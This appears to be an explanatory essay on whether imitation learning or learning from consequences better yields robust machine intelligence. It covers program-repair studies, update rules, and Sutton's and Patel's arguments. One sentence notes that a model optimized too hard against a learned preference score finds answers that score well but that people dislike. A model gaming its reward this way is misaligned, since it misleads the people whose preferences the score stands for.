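# Imitation and Learning from Consequences as Routes to Robust Machine Intelligence

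## Learning from examples and learning from consequences

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine to act. An imitation learner studies records of what a demonstrator did and adjusts itself until it does the same in the same situation. A reinforcement learner acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher more often. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through both kinds of training, and researchers disagree about how capable a machine could become through imitation learning alone.

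Program repair is a small example of the difference. The system receives faulty code and must produce a corrected version, called a patch. It can copy from the many repairs programmers have recorded, and a computer can also compile and test a new patch. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2021) describes a bug in a Java mathematics library. The faulty line divides a whole number, `dim`, by 2, and Java discards the fraction. A programmer fixed it by replacing `-dim / 2` with `-0.5 * dim`. Training a network on such pairs of faulty and corrected code lowers its loss, a number that grows as the network's output differs, token by token, from the recorded patch (a token is a word or part of one).

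Ye and colleagues computed the loss for two candidate patches. The candidate `-d * dim` differs from the programmer's version in a single token, but the program does not compile because no variable `d` exists. The candidate `-dim / 2d` differs in three tokens but is correct, because `2d` is Java's notation for 2 as a number that can have a fractional part. The broken patch has a loss of 0.1157 and the correct patch has a loss of 0.4224, so the broken patch rates better by the measure that imitation uses.

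Running the program is an easy way to get the missing information. Ye and colleagues first trained their network by plain imitation, then put its patches through the compiler, the project's own tests and additional automatically generated tests. The further a patch got through these checks, the larger its reward, which scaled the loss. Among the network's top thirty candidates per bug, 45.3% compiled, a modest gain over the 39% for the best earlier system. The method still relied on the recorded patch. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) presents a method that scores a repair only by whether all the tests pass afterwards. Failed attempts become new bugs to practise on.

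*BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one 32-billion-parameter model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and measured it on 500 real Python bugs. The model repaired 17.8% of them before this training, 23.4% after imitating patches from a stronger model, and 38.3% after reinforcement learning with a reward that a second model had learned from test runs. Crediting individual edited lines raised this to 40.7%. Imitation can achieve more than the small first gain suggests. Li and colleagues also list SWE-Gym, a system that other researchers trained on the same base model by supervised learning, at 32.0% in its developers' own tests. The imitation stage in *BoostAPR* also relied on test results, because Li and colleagues ran the stronger model's patches and kept only the 35% or so that passed every test.

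Imitation and learning from consequences each have a characteristic weakness. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce everything in the record, including, as *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out, the demonstrator's unfounded leaps and pointless loops. A model that learns from consequences gets very little information from a test result. A patch that passes 99% of the tests and fails one gets the same zero as a patch that is not valid code, and when a fifty-line patch fails, the result does not show which line was at fault.

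### The two update rules

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a function that maps each state to a probability for every available action. For a thermostat, the state is the room temperature and the actions are heater on and heater off. For a language model, the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. We write $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training means changing $\theta$.

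In imitation learning the learner sees a demonstrator's states and actions and never sees a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that the demonstrator can be any policy at all, good or bad; the learner's aim is to do about as well. Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It treats the records as a prediction exercise and looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

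$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Next-token prediction is this same objective applied to text, with the writer as the demonstrator. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$; if it is 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. The average loss over all tokens is the model's log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy or pretraining loss, and lower is better.

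*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the size of the update. The model assigns each token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient raises the recorded token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. So the correction is large when the recorded token was unexpected and close to zero when it was expected, regardless of whether the token was a good choice.

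Reinforcement learning starts from a loop: the system observes a state, acts, receives a reward, and finds itself in a new state. The aim is the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, changes the network after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

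Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $r$ the reward and $b$ a baseline, commonly the average reward of recent attempts. The gradient term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more probable. The update moves $\theta$ in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below. Subtracting the baseline makes single updates much less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because the gradient term averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy.

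Behaviour cloning follows the same gradient with the factor $(r-b)$ replaced by 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents imitation as a policy gradient with a constant weight. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, argue that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

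In imitation, the copied action comes from someone else and its weight is never negative, so demonstrations never directly teach the model to avoid anything. Imitation and learning from consequences also differ in the states they train on. *Rethinking Token Reweighting* notes that a method can draw the next token from the model's own probabilities but still place it after a recorded prefix, so the model never has to continue from its own earlier choices.

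### A choice between two actions

Suppose a policy picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. Demonstrators always choose A, which gives a reward of 1, although B gives a reward of 2.

One step of behaviour cloning, with a step size of 1 and one score per action, raises the probability of A from 0.90 to about 0.917. More demonstrations raise it closer to 1. The imitator's expected reward falls even though it is copying the demonstrations correctly.

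Suppose the policy now makes eight attempts, with their average reward as the baseline. With probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, all eight are A. Every reward then equals the average, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. If exactly one attempt is B, the average is 1.125, so the B attempt gets a weight of $+0.875$ and each A attempt gets $-0.125$. Averaging the eight updates raises the probability of B from 0.10 to about 0.12. This raises the probability that the next batch contains at least one B from 0.57 to 0.65, which makes a further increase more likely.

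If B had started at one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of batches would have contained it. The same expression arises in language model training, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. In their method, a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$ and tries $N$ times has an effective weight of $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance of at least one success. When that weight is close to zero, the model learns almost nothing from the prompt. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, refining the algorithm will not help.

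A single demonstration would have shown the learner B immediately, whereas finding it by chance, at one in a thousand, takes about 125 batches on average. Foster and colleagues list this as an advantage of imitation, since it removes the need to explore. They add that in many tasks, such as a robot's grasping an object, demonstrating the right behaviour is far easier than specifying a reward for it. Reward can correct the demonstrators' mistakes, but only about actions that someone or something has tried.

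### The training stages of a language model

Developers usually put imitation first. Song and colleagues give the conventional order as pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning are all behaviour cloning on different records. Pretraining fits a new network to a vast body of general text, and midtraining continues on a smaller, curated body. The resulting base model continues documents. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with further questions about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in text. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, then trains the model on example answers, after which it replies that the capital is Paris. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the question's tokens so that the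 model learns to write answers and not questions.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. The scores may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as running code or comparing a number with the known result. Developers call a score from an automatic check a verifiable reward. Post-training usually refers to everything after pretraining and midtraining.

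The order is less tidy in practice. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, began with a small set of worked examples, ran reinforcement learning, used the best outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models by reward and then distilling them into one model. Song and colleagues question whether the stages need to be separate. They mixed the sources of data throughout training, which gave higher accuracy for the same total computation in controlled puzzle experiments with a small model.

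### Between the two poles

Many methods fall between plain copying and plain trial and error. Two useful questions about such a method are who wrote the output that the model learns from and what determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it.

| Method | Who writes the output | What sets the strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | Nothing beyond its presence in the data |
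| Offline distillation | A teacher model | The teacher's choice of tokens, or its probabilities |
| Imitating successful attempts | The model itself or a teacher | A check that keeps some attempts and drops the rest |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probability for each token |
| Learning from human preferences | The model itself | A prediction of which answer people would prefer |
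| Learning from verifiable rewards | The model itself | An automatic check of the result |

**Human preferences** are used for training when answers can't be checked for correctness. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer either one, but neither is correct. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model trains against that score. This is learning from consequences, since the model acts and is changed by the response. But the consequence is a person's opinion, and mostly a machine's estimate of that opinion. If the language model is optimized too heavily against the score, it finds answers that score well but that people would not like, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model. In program repair, the contrast would be between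 a reviewer approving a patch after reading it and the patch passing a test. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, base their case for grounded rewards on that difference.

**Imitating successful attempts** looks like the opposite arrangement. The model produces perhaps ten to thirty answers to each question, a checker or reward model picks out the good ones, and developers fine-tune the model on those with ordinary supervised learning. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and notes that developers use it widely but document it little. The training step is pure behaviour cloning. In the two-action example, though, a filter that kept only attempts with a reward of 2 would leave only B to copy, so the policy would move to B.

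Davis and Recht show that copying one's own successes belongs with reinforcement learning, however it is implemented. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise follows the gradient of the average of $p$ over the questions. Copying only the correct answers approximately follows the gradient of the average of $\log p$. Both averages are highest when every answer is correct, but the slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so copying gives a question the model solves one time in a hundred fifty times the relative weight of one it solves half the time. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either scaling.

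The version in which a teacher makes the attempts is harder to classify. Li and colleagues filtered another model's patches by running them. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, let a stronger model try each mathematics problem up to 128 times and kept one correct solution for the student to copy. Both studies chose examples by their results, but the student made no attempts of its own, so its particular mistakes were never corrected.

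**Distillation** trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model. In the offline form the teacher writes and the student copies, sometimes learning the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens and not only the one chosen. In the on-policy form the student writes, and the teacher reports how probable it would have found each token. Lambert gives a common implementation, which takes the policy-gradient formula and puts

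$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

in the place of $(r-b)$. The student thus practises in situations it has itself created and gets a signal on every token, which is much denser than one test result at the end.

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) class on-policy distillation as online imitation, despite its reinforcement learning machinery, because the learner has no access to the reward. The two-action example supports this. If the teacher picks A with probability 0.99 and the student picks it with probability 0.9, the weight is $\log(0.99/0.9)\approx +0.10$ when the student tries A and $\log(0.01/0.1)\approx -2.3$ when it tries B. Training therefore discourages the student from picking B, even though B is the better action. A teacher that had learned from reward would give better guidance,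 and the student would then learn from consequences indirectly, through the teacher.

Song and colleagues go furthest in blending the training stages. They describe every stage, including suitable forms of reinforcement learning, as fitting a model to some distribution of text, and conclude that the separation between the stages is not fundamental. They are right about the learning rule, and this refutes any argument that raising log-probabilities is in itself a lesser form of learning. But the data are not interchangeable, because the target for reinforcement learning in their scheme is the set of the current model's own successful outputs, which changes with the model and can be determined only by running the model and checking what it produces. The dispute about imitation therefore remains, but it is about where the text comes from and how it has been tested.

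### Four meanings of "robust"

Much of that dispute is about robustness, a word people use for at least four abilities. A system can have one without the others, so evidence about one is little help in judging the rest.

Robustness most commonly means coping with unfamiliar situations. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift. Li and colleagues trained their repair model only on Python and tested it on 835 Java bugs. It repaired 11.3% of them before training, 14.9% after the imitation stage and 24.8% at the end of training. Song and colleagues tested the same ability with puzzles larger than any in the training data.

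Recovering from one's own mistakes is a special case with its own theory, because here the system itself has created the unfamiliar situation. A coding agent that edits the wrong file early on must continue with the project in a state that no demonstrator ever left it in. Foster and colleagues describe the worry that small departures from the expert lead the learner to places where it imitates less accurately, and so to larger departures. How serious this is depends partly on the task. Their recoverability parameter measures the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. That harm is close to zero for a typing error in a draft, but may be total for a deleted database. In language models, the related gap between the texts a model trains on and the texts it produces itself is called exposure bias.

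A system's ability to withstand opponents is harder to measure. An opponent looks for cases where the system fails and then presents those, so a high average score offers little protection. Even a system that handles accidental novelty well may fail against a deliberate attack. For example, someone might hide instructions to a coding agent inside a bug report, or steer a game-playing program into a position that good players never reach.

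The remaining meaning is continuing to learn. Even a capable language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. Song and colleagues treat this as a separate question from generalisation, and ask whether a trained model is a good starting point for learning new tasks and whether it keeps its old abilities as it learns them. Either kind of training could continue. A system could keep learning from demonstrations as long as somebody supplied new ones, while a system that learns from consequences needs a world it can act in and some way of telling how its actions turned out.

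## The argument that an imitator has no goal and no truth to learn from

Richard Sutton doubts that an imitator has any way of telling how its actions turned out, and thinks this makes a language model the wrong foundation for an intelligent machine. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. He argued the case at length in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview for Patel's podcast. It has five premises:

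1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A system without goals merely behaves.
2. Predicting text is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.
3. Without a goal, no answer is right or wrong. Prior knowledge is an early belief about the truth, so a system with no truth to check against cannot have any.
4. The world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance, so a mind has to go on learning while it is in use.
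5. Methods that build on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that improve with more computation.

Sutton concludes that developers shouldn't start from a language model even if they plan to add learning from experience later. Patel agrees that machines will have to learn from experience, but he disputes that imitation is a bad way to begin.

### Whether imitation can prepare a system for reward

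Patel didn't contest the definition of intelligence, but he replied that a language model has a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton answered that the tokens simply arrive and that the model has no influence on them. Patel's follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true token. That describes the update rule fairly, but it doesn't answer Sutton. A pretraining document continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, whereas a coding agent's edit to a file determines what the agent sees next.

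Patel concedes that a model trained on text learns what a person was likely to say, whether or not it is true. He mainly replies that this training still helps the model learn from the truth later. Models further trained by reward have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole applications, and he argues that no one could have trained them to do so by reward from scratch.

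The arithmetic supports Patel's argument. A network with random weights that chooses among 50,000 tokens has a chance of about $10^{-470}$ of producing a particular 100-token solution. Many other wordings would also be correct, but far too few to make a correct answer likely, so there would be no correct solutions for reward to strengthen. Programs that learn Go from scratch avoid this problem because every game they play against themselves has a winner.

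Sutton is right that prior knowledge needs a truth to be about, but a learner can acquire the knowledge before having a truth to test it against. A traveller can memorise a phrasebook at home and discover abroad which phrases work. Similarly, a base model's probabilities become testable guesses once developers add a verifiable reward.

When Patel brought up the Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of known rules is a kind of planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. By June 2026 he was basing the distinction on evaluation instead. In a speech reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variants, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He said ordinary generative models produce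 variants but can't evaluate them. He named several systems that can make true discoveries because something evaluates their output, including the theorem prover AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Claude Code runs on a language model that began by imitating. So by Sutton's account, his premises about goals and truth apply to a model that has only imitated, and they stop applying once a test or a proof checker evaluates what the model does. This helps only with tasks that have such a check, and The Decoder notes that nobody knows how far the approach extends beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

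### Imitation in children and animals

Sutton also argues from how animals learn. When Patel said that children first learn by imitation, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

Sutton gave a more precise reason in 2026, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Supervised learning requires examples of the correct output, and an animal's output is muscle movement. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed, Sutton's former student, added that if he copied Sutton's exact mouth movements, he would make a different sound.

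Studies disagree about whether newborns imitate. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that infants two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out a tongue or opened a mouth. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, followed 106 infants from one to nine weeks of age and used many more comparison gestures. The infants were as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one as after seeing the same one. Meltzoff and others reanalysed these data in 2018 and argued that the infants did copy tongue movements. A meta-analysis by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues (2021) found a positive average effect, but its size depended on which research group ran the study. This is weak support for an inborn ability to imitate, and Sutton could reasonably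 doubt that there is one.

For older children the evidence goes against him. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included poking a stick into the top of the box, which did nothing. When a transparent box made it clear that this step was useless, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children kept copying it. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children copied such steps even when directly warned not to. The habit may be partly cultural, since Berl and Hewlett (2015) found much less of it among children of the Aka, who forage in the Congo Basin. But where it occurs, it is hard to explain as learning from consequences, because the copied step has no effect.

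Such faithful copying can be useful. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that no one could work them all out alone, so a novice has to copy the elders. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) has an even better example in bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for days before cooking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining poison causes harm over years. A cook who learned only from noticeable consequences would probably stop at boiling.

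Consequences still produced the right recipe, but over generations, as successful practices survived and people copied them. Sutton told Patel that he agreed, and called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error. That may be true for a squirrel, but an engineer learns most of what they know from other people.

Songbirds show how copying and trial and error can work together. A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song and later practises until its own singing matches. Konishi (1965) deafened young sparrows that had heard adult song but had not yet practised, and they never sang normally. The memorised song is the target, and the bird finds the right muscle movements by listening to its own attempts. Sutton is therefore right that animals don't receive examples of the muscle movements they must produce, though he goes too far in denying that they imitate. His point about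 muscles has little bearing on language models, because their output is text, and people have recorded enormous numbers of examples of it.

### The bitter lesson

The premise about computation comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay reviews 70 years of AI research and describes the same pattern in several fields. Researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but simpler methods that used far more computation then overtook them. In chess, a computer using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

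Whether language models belong with the methods that won in this history depends on what counts as building in knowledge. The speech systems that the essay praises learned from huge training sets and replaced rules that researchers had written by hand. Pretraining is also a simple method that improves with computation. But Sutton wanted agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a base model is largely a store of human discoveries.

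Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, an analogy he takes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Coal and oil will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He expects someone will eventually build a system that learns everything from scratch and surpasses the alternatives, but it doesn't follow that the first very capable systems must be built without human data.

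Sutton told Patel that human knowledge is not in principle a bad place to start, but that starting there has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to it. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years that need not hold for the next 70. Used as a premise, it is therefore a prediction about researchers' habits, and developers who have added reinforcement learning to their language models have already at least partly broken the habit.

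Patel restates the lesson as making the best use of computation, and this version is harder to answer. Developers spend most of a language model's computation on serving users, and the model learns nothing during that time. Even in its reinforcement learning stage, it works on tasks that people prepared. By that standard, much of the model's computation is wasted.

### A world too big to teach in advance

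Sutton and Javed call their reason for continual learning the big world hypothesis. According to the summary of a talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world is for many problems several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. It must use an approximation, and an approximation that is good for one part of the world is poor elsewhere. Patel brought up a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what clients prefer and how the company works. Sutton answered with this hypothesis, because no training could have included those details in advance.

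A simple calculation shows why continued learning can help. Suppose a system can store a single number, which it uses to predict a quantity that is 0 in one region and 10 in another. It alternates between the regions, spending a hundred steps in each. The best fixed prediction is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. Another system moves its number halfway towards each new observation. Its first three squared errors after a change of region are 100, 25 and 6.25, and the total over the hundred steps is about 133, or 1.3 per step.

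If the system can store two numbers and a sign shows which region it is in, it can store 0 and 10, stop learning and make no errors. A large language model resembles this bigger system because its weights cover many situations and the conversation shows which one it is in. The case for continual learning therefore rests on situations that the training didn't cover, such as a third region where the quantity is 37.

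In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the argument hold for agents of any size. They model the agent as a program running inside the larger computation that is its world, so the world always has more capacity than the agent. In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. That result is weaker than it sounds, because they measure success by how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped, so an agent that stops scores zero by definition. Their experiments are more informative about present technology. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad class to which language models belong, struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as their capacity grew.

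Patel accepts that machines need to learn on the job, but replies that language models already do something like it within a conversation. A coding agent that sees a test fail can abandon its first idea and use the error message to find another. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed, but the text it takes into account changes.

Sutton doesn't count adapting in context as learning. "Their weights never change," he said in the interview with Sequoia. But an earlier footnote by Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), uses a broader definition, under which a reinforcement learning algorithm can adapt by any means, such as changing its weights or adapting in context to feedback from the environment. The broader definition is better, since a system that does better because of an earlier failure has learned something, whether the change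 is in its weights or in its working text.

The mechanism does affect how much a system can learn and how long the learning lasts. The agent loses what it discovered about the failed test when the conversation ends, unless a program saves it as a note. Sutton's more substantial objection is that a network forms new concepts while its weights are changing, and that this stops when developers freeze them. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of their body's position. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A robot might read a note in its context to watch its feet, but it is unlikely to learn a new way of walking from that note.

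Patel suggests that a model could learn to call supervised fine-tuning as a tool and so teach itself whatever doesn't fit into its context. He says the simplest version, training on every token the model observes, reportedly works badly. Javed says the usual difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what it learned earlier. Some developers avoid this by collecting data from many users before each update, but that doesn't let one user teach a model something specific.

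Training by reward weakens this premise less than the other four. A reward-trained model has had goals and has learned from results, but once developers freeze its weights, it can adapt to new parts of the world only through its context.

### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Silver and Sutton published some months before the Patel interview, is more favorable to existing systems. They write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. They expect the new era to combine the breadth of language models with the ability of game-playing programs to discover things for themselves. Their leading example, AlphaProof, learned in very nearly the sequence Patel defends. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

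Silver and Sutton want agents to have long streams of experience, whereas most conversations with a language model are short and little carries over from one to the next. Their imagined examples include a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep, activity and diet over months and adjusts its advice, and a tutor that follows a student for years. A scientific agent might run experiments over a long period, accepting steps that bring no immediate benefit.

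A goal that is years away creates a problem, which Patel illustrated with a founder who waits ten years for a company to pay off. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method he developed in the 1980s. The system learns a value function $V(s)$, its prediction of total future reward from state $s$. After an action brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

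where $\gamma$ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program with $\gamma = 1$ rates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and now rates it at 0.7. The game isn't over, so $r$ is zero, but $\delta$ is $+0.2$ and the program can reinforce the capture at once. In the same way, a founder who signs a first customer needn't wait ten years to learn that this was progress.

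Patel also worried that rewards contain too little information. A pass or fail at the end of an episode tens of thousands of tokens long supplies at most one bit. Sutton replied that an agent learns from everything it senses, by predicting what will follow its actions, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that learning. Most of the learning in his design is therefore prediction, as in pretraining, but the agent predicts the results of its own actions rather than other people's words.

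Silver and Sutton's other main proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is grounded reward, which comes from what happens once someone acts on the agent's answer. An agent that learns from an expert's opinion of its answers can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. An expert can judge a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, but the person who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty. A health assistant's reward could be based on resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor's on exam results, and a materials science agent's on the measured strength of a new material.

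People would still choose the goals. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network would select and combine the relevant signals into a reward, and the user's later satisfaction would be used to correct that choice. This is necessary because a grounded signal can still be a poor measure of what someone wants, as when a tutor raises exam results by teaching only what is on the exam.

Silver and Sutton's best argument for such contact with the world is historical. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained to reason like people of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get beyond each way of thinking. This is a good argument for adding something to imitation, but it doesn't show that an agent should start without Newton's mechanics.

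### Sutton, Silver and their companies in 2026

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. In the interview with Sequoia, Sutton called language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because they let developers use enormous amounts of computation. He said they become a negative example as human text runs short and their dependence on it holds them back. He also praised them as an unexpected scientific breakthrough that amounts to perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

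Developers hope to overcome the shortage with synthetic data, which is training data that programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake" because such data describe a world much smaller than the real one, which contains friction, worn motors and other people's minds. Javed added that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. For example, a company training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who know what the data should look like.

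The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers build those simulators and correct them whenever the cars behave differently on real roads. He would rather have an agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His objection to hand-built simulators is serious wherever a system has to work in the physical world. It is weaker in programming, where a model can write a synthetic bug, attempt a repair and check it with real tests, as in the self-play method for software agents.

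Sutton and Javed have softened their position on pretraining. Javed said developers can do as much of it as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. But he doesn't think they can simply add this ability to an existing model, because his algorithms have to learn how to learn from the beginning of training. One part of the plan gives every weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. Another part, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network doesn't lose its ability to change. Sutton hopes to combine them in the next couple of years. They eventually aim for a mind with a trillion parameters running on 20 watts, which Javed said is impossible with current technology.

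David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a purer test of the case against imitation. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of the company's investors, promises a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation and hired several researchers who worked on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

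Neither Oak Lab nor Ineffable appears to have published results. Oak Lab has described its plans and the earlier history of its algorithms, but no new system. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked for papers, benchmarks and demonstrations from Ineffable and found none. FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable's first public result is November 2027, and it gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments.

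## What a machine can learn by predicting text

Sutton says that an imitator has no truth to learn from. The main argument against him is that text depends on whatever produced it, so a network that predicts text well enough has to model those sources too. The numbers in a chemistry paper come from an experiment, and anyone trying to predict them needs to know some chemistry. Similarly, a stock market report depends on the market, and an error log depends on the machine that produced it.

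Ilya Sutskever argued in a 2023 interview with Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that this is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics of human writing requires working out what creates them. His best-known example, quoted in the online notes *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, is a detective novel. The network has to predict the criminal's name when the detective is about to announce it on the last page.

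### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

A novelist who chooses the criminal before writing a mystery doesn't have to deduce who did it, but a network predicting the text does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued more generally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A network that has read only "8633" has to find the factors, which takes 24 divisions if it tries each prime in turn. Multiplying primes hundreds of digits long is still quick, but factoring the result is so hard that widely used encryption relies on it.

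Human errors are also harder to predict than to make, because predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing them well. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who convincingly imitates someone's errors without being prone to them herself.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task, predicting text, is harder than being a human. Commenters on his essay objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Perfect chess and computing unlimited digits of pi are also beyond any human, but training on a task with no human ceiling doesn't guarantee superhuman results. The objection is right about the wording, but it leaves intact the narrower claim that the objective goes on rewarding improvement after a network reaches the level of the people who wrote the text. That claim doesn't establish how far a real network will get, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously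 won't factor large numbers.

### What the loss rewards

The mathematics makes the narrower claim precise. Let $P(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next in some context and $Q(x)$ the model's probability. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

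The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove, so training can lower only the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

Suppose that in some body of text, 80% of the sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". The entropy is 0.72 bits (using logarithms to base 2), and a model that gives the two cities 80% and 20% has exactly that loss. An even split has a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% has a loss of 1.34 bits, the highest of the three, although Canberra is the capital. A perfect predictor is therefore a model of what people write, including their errors.

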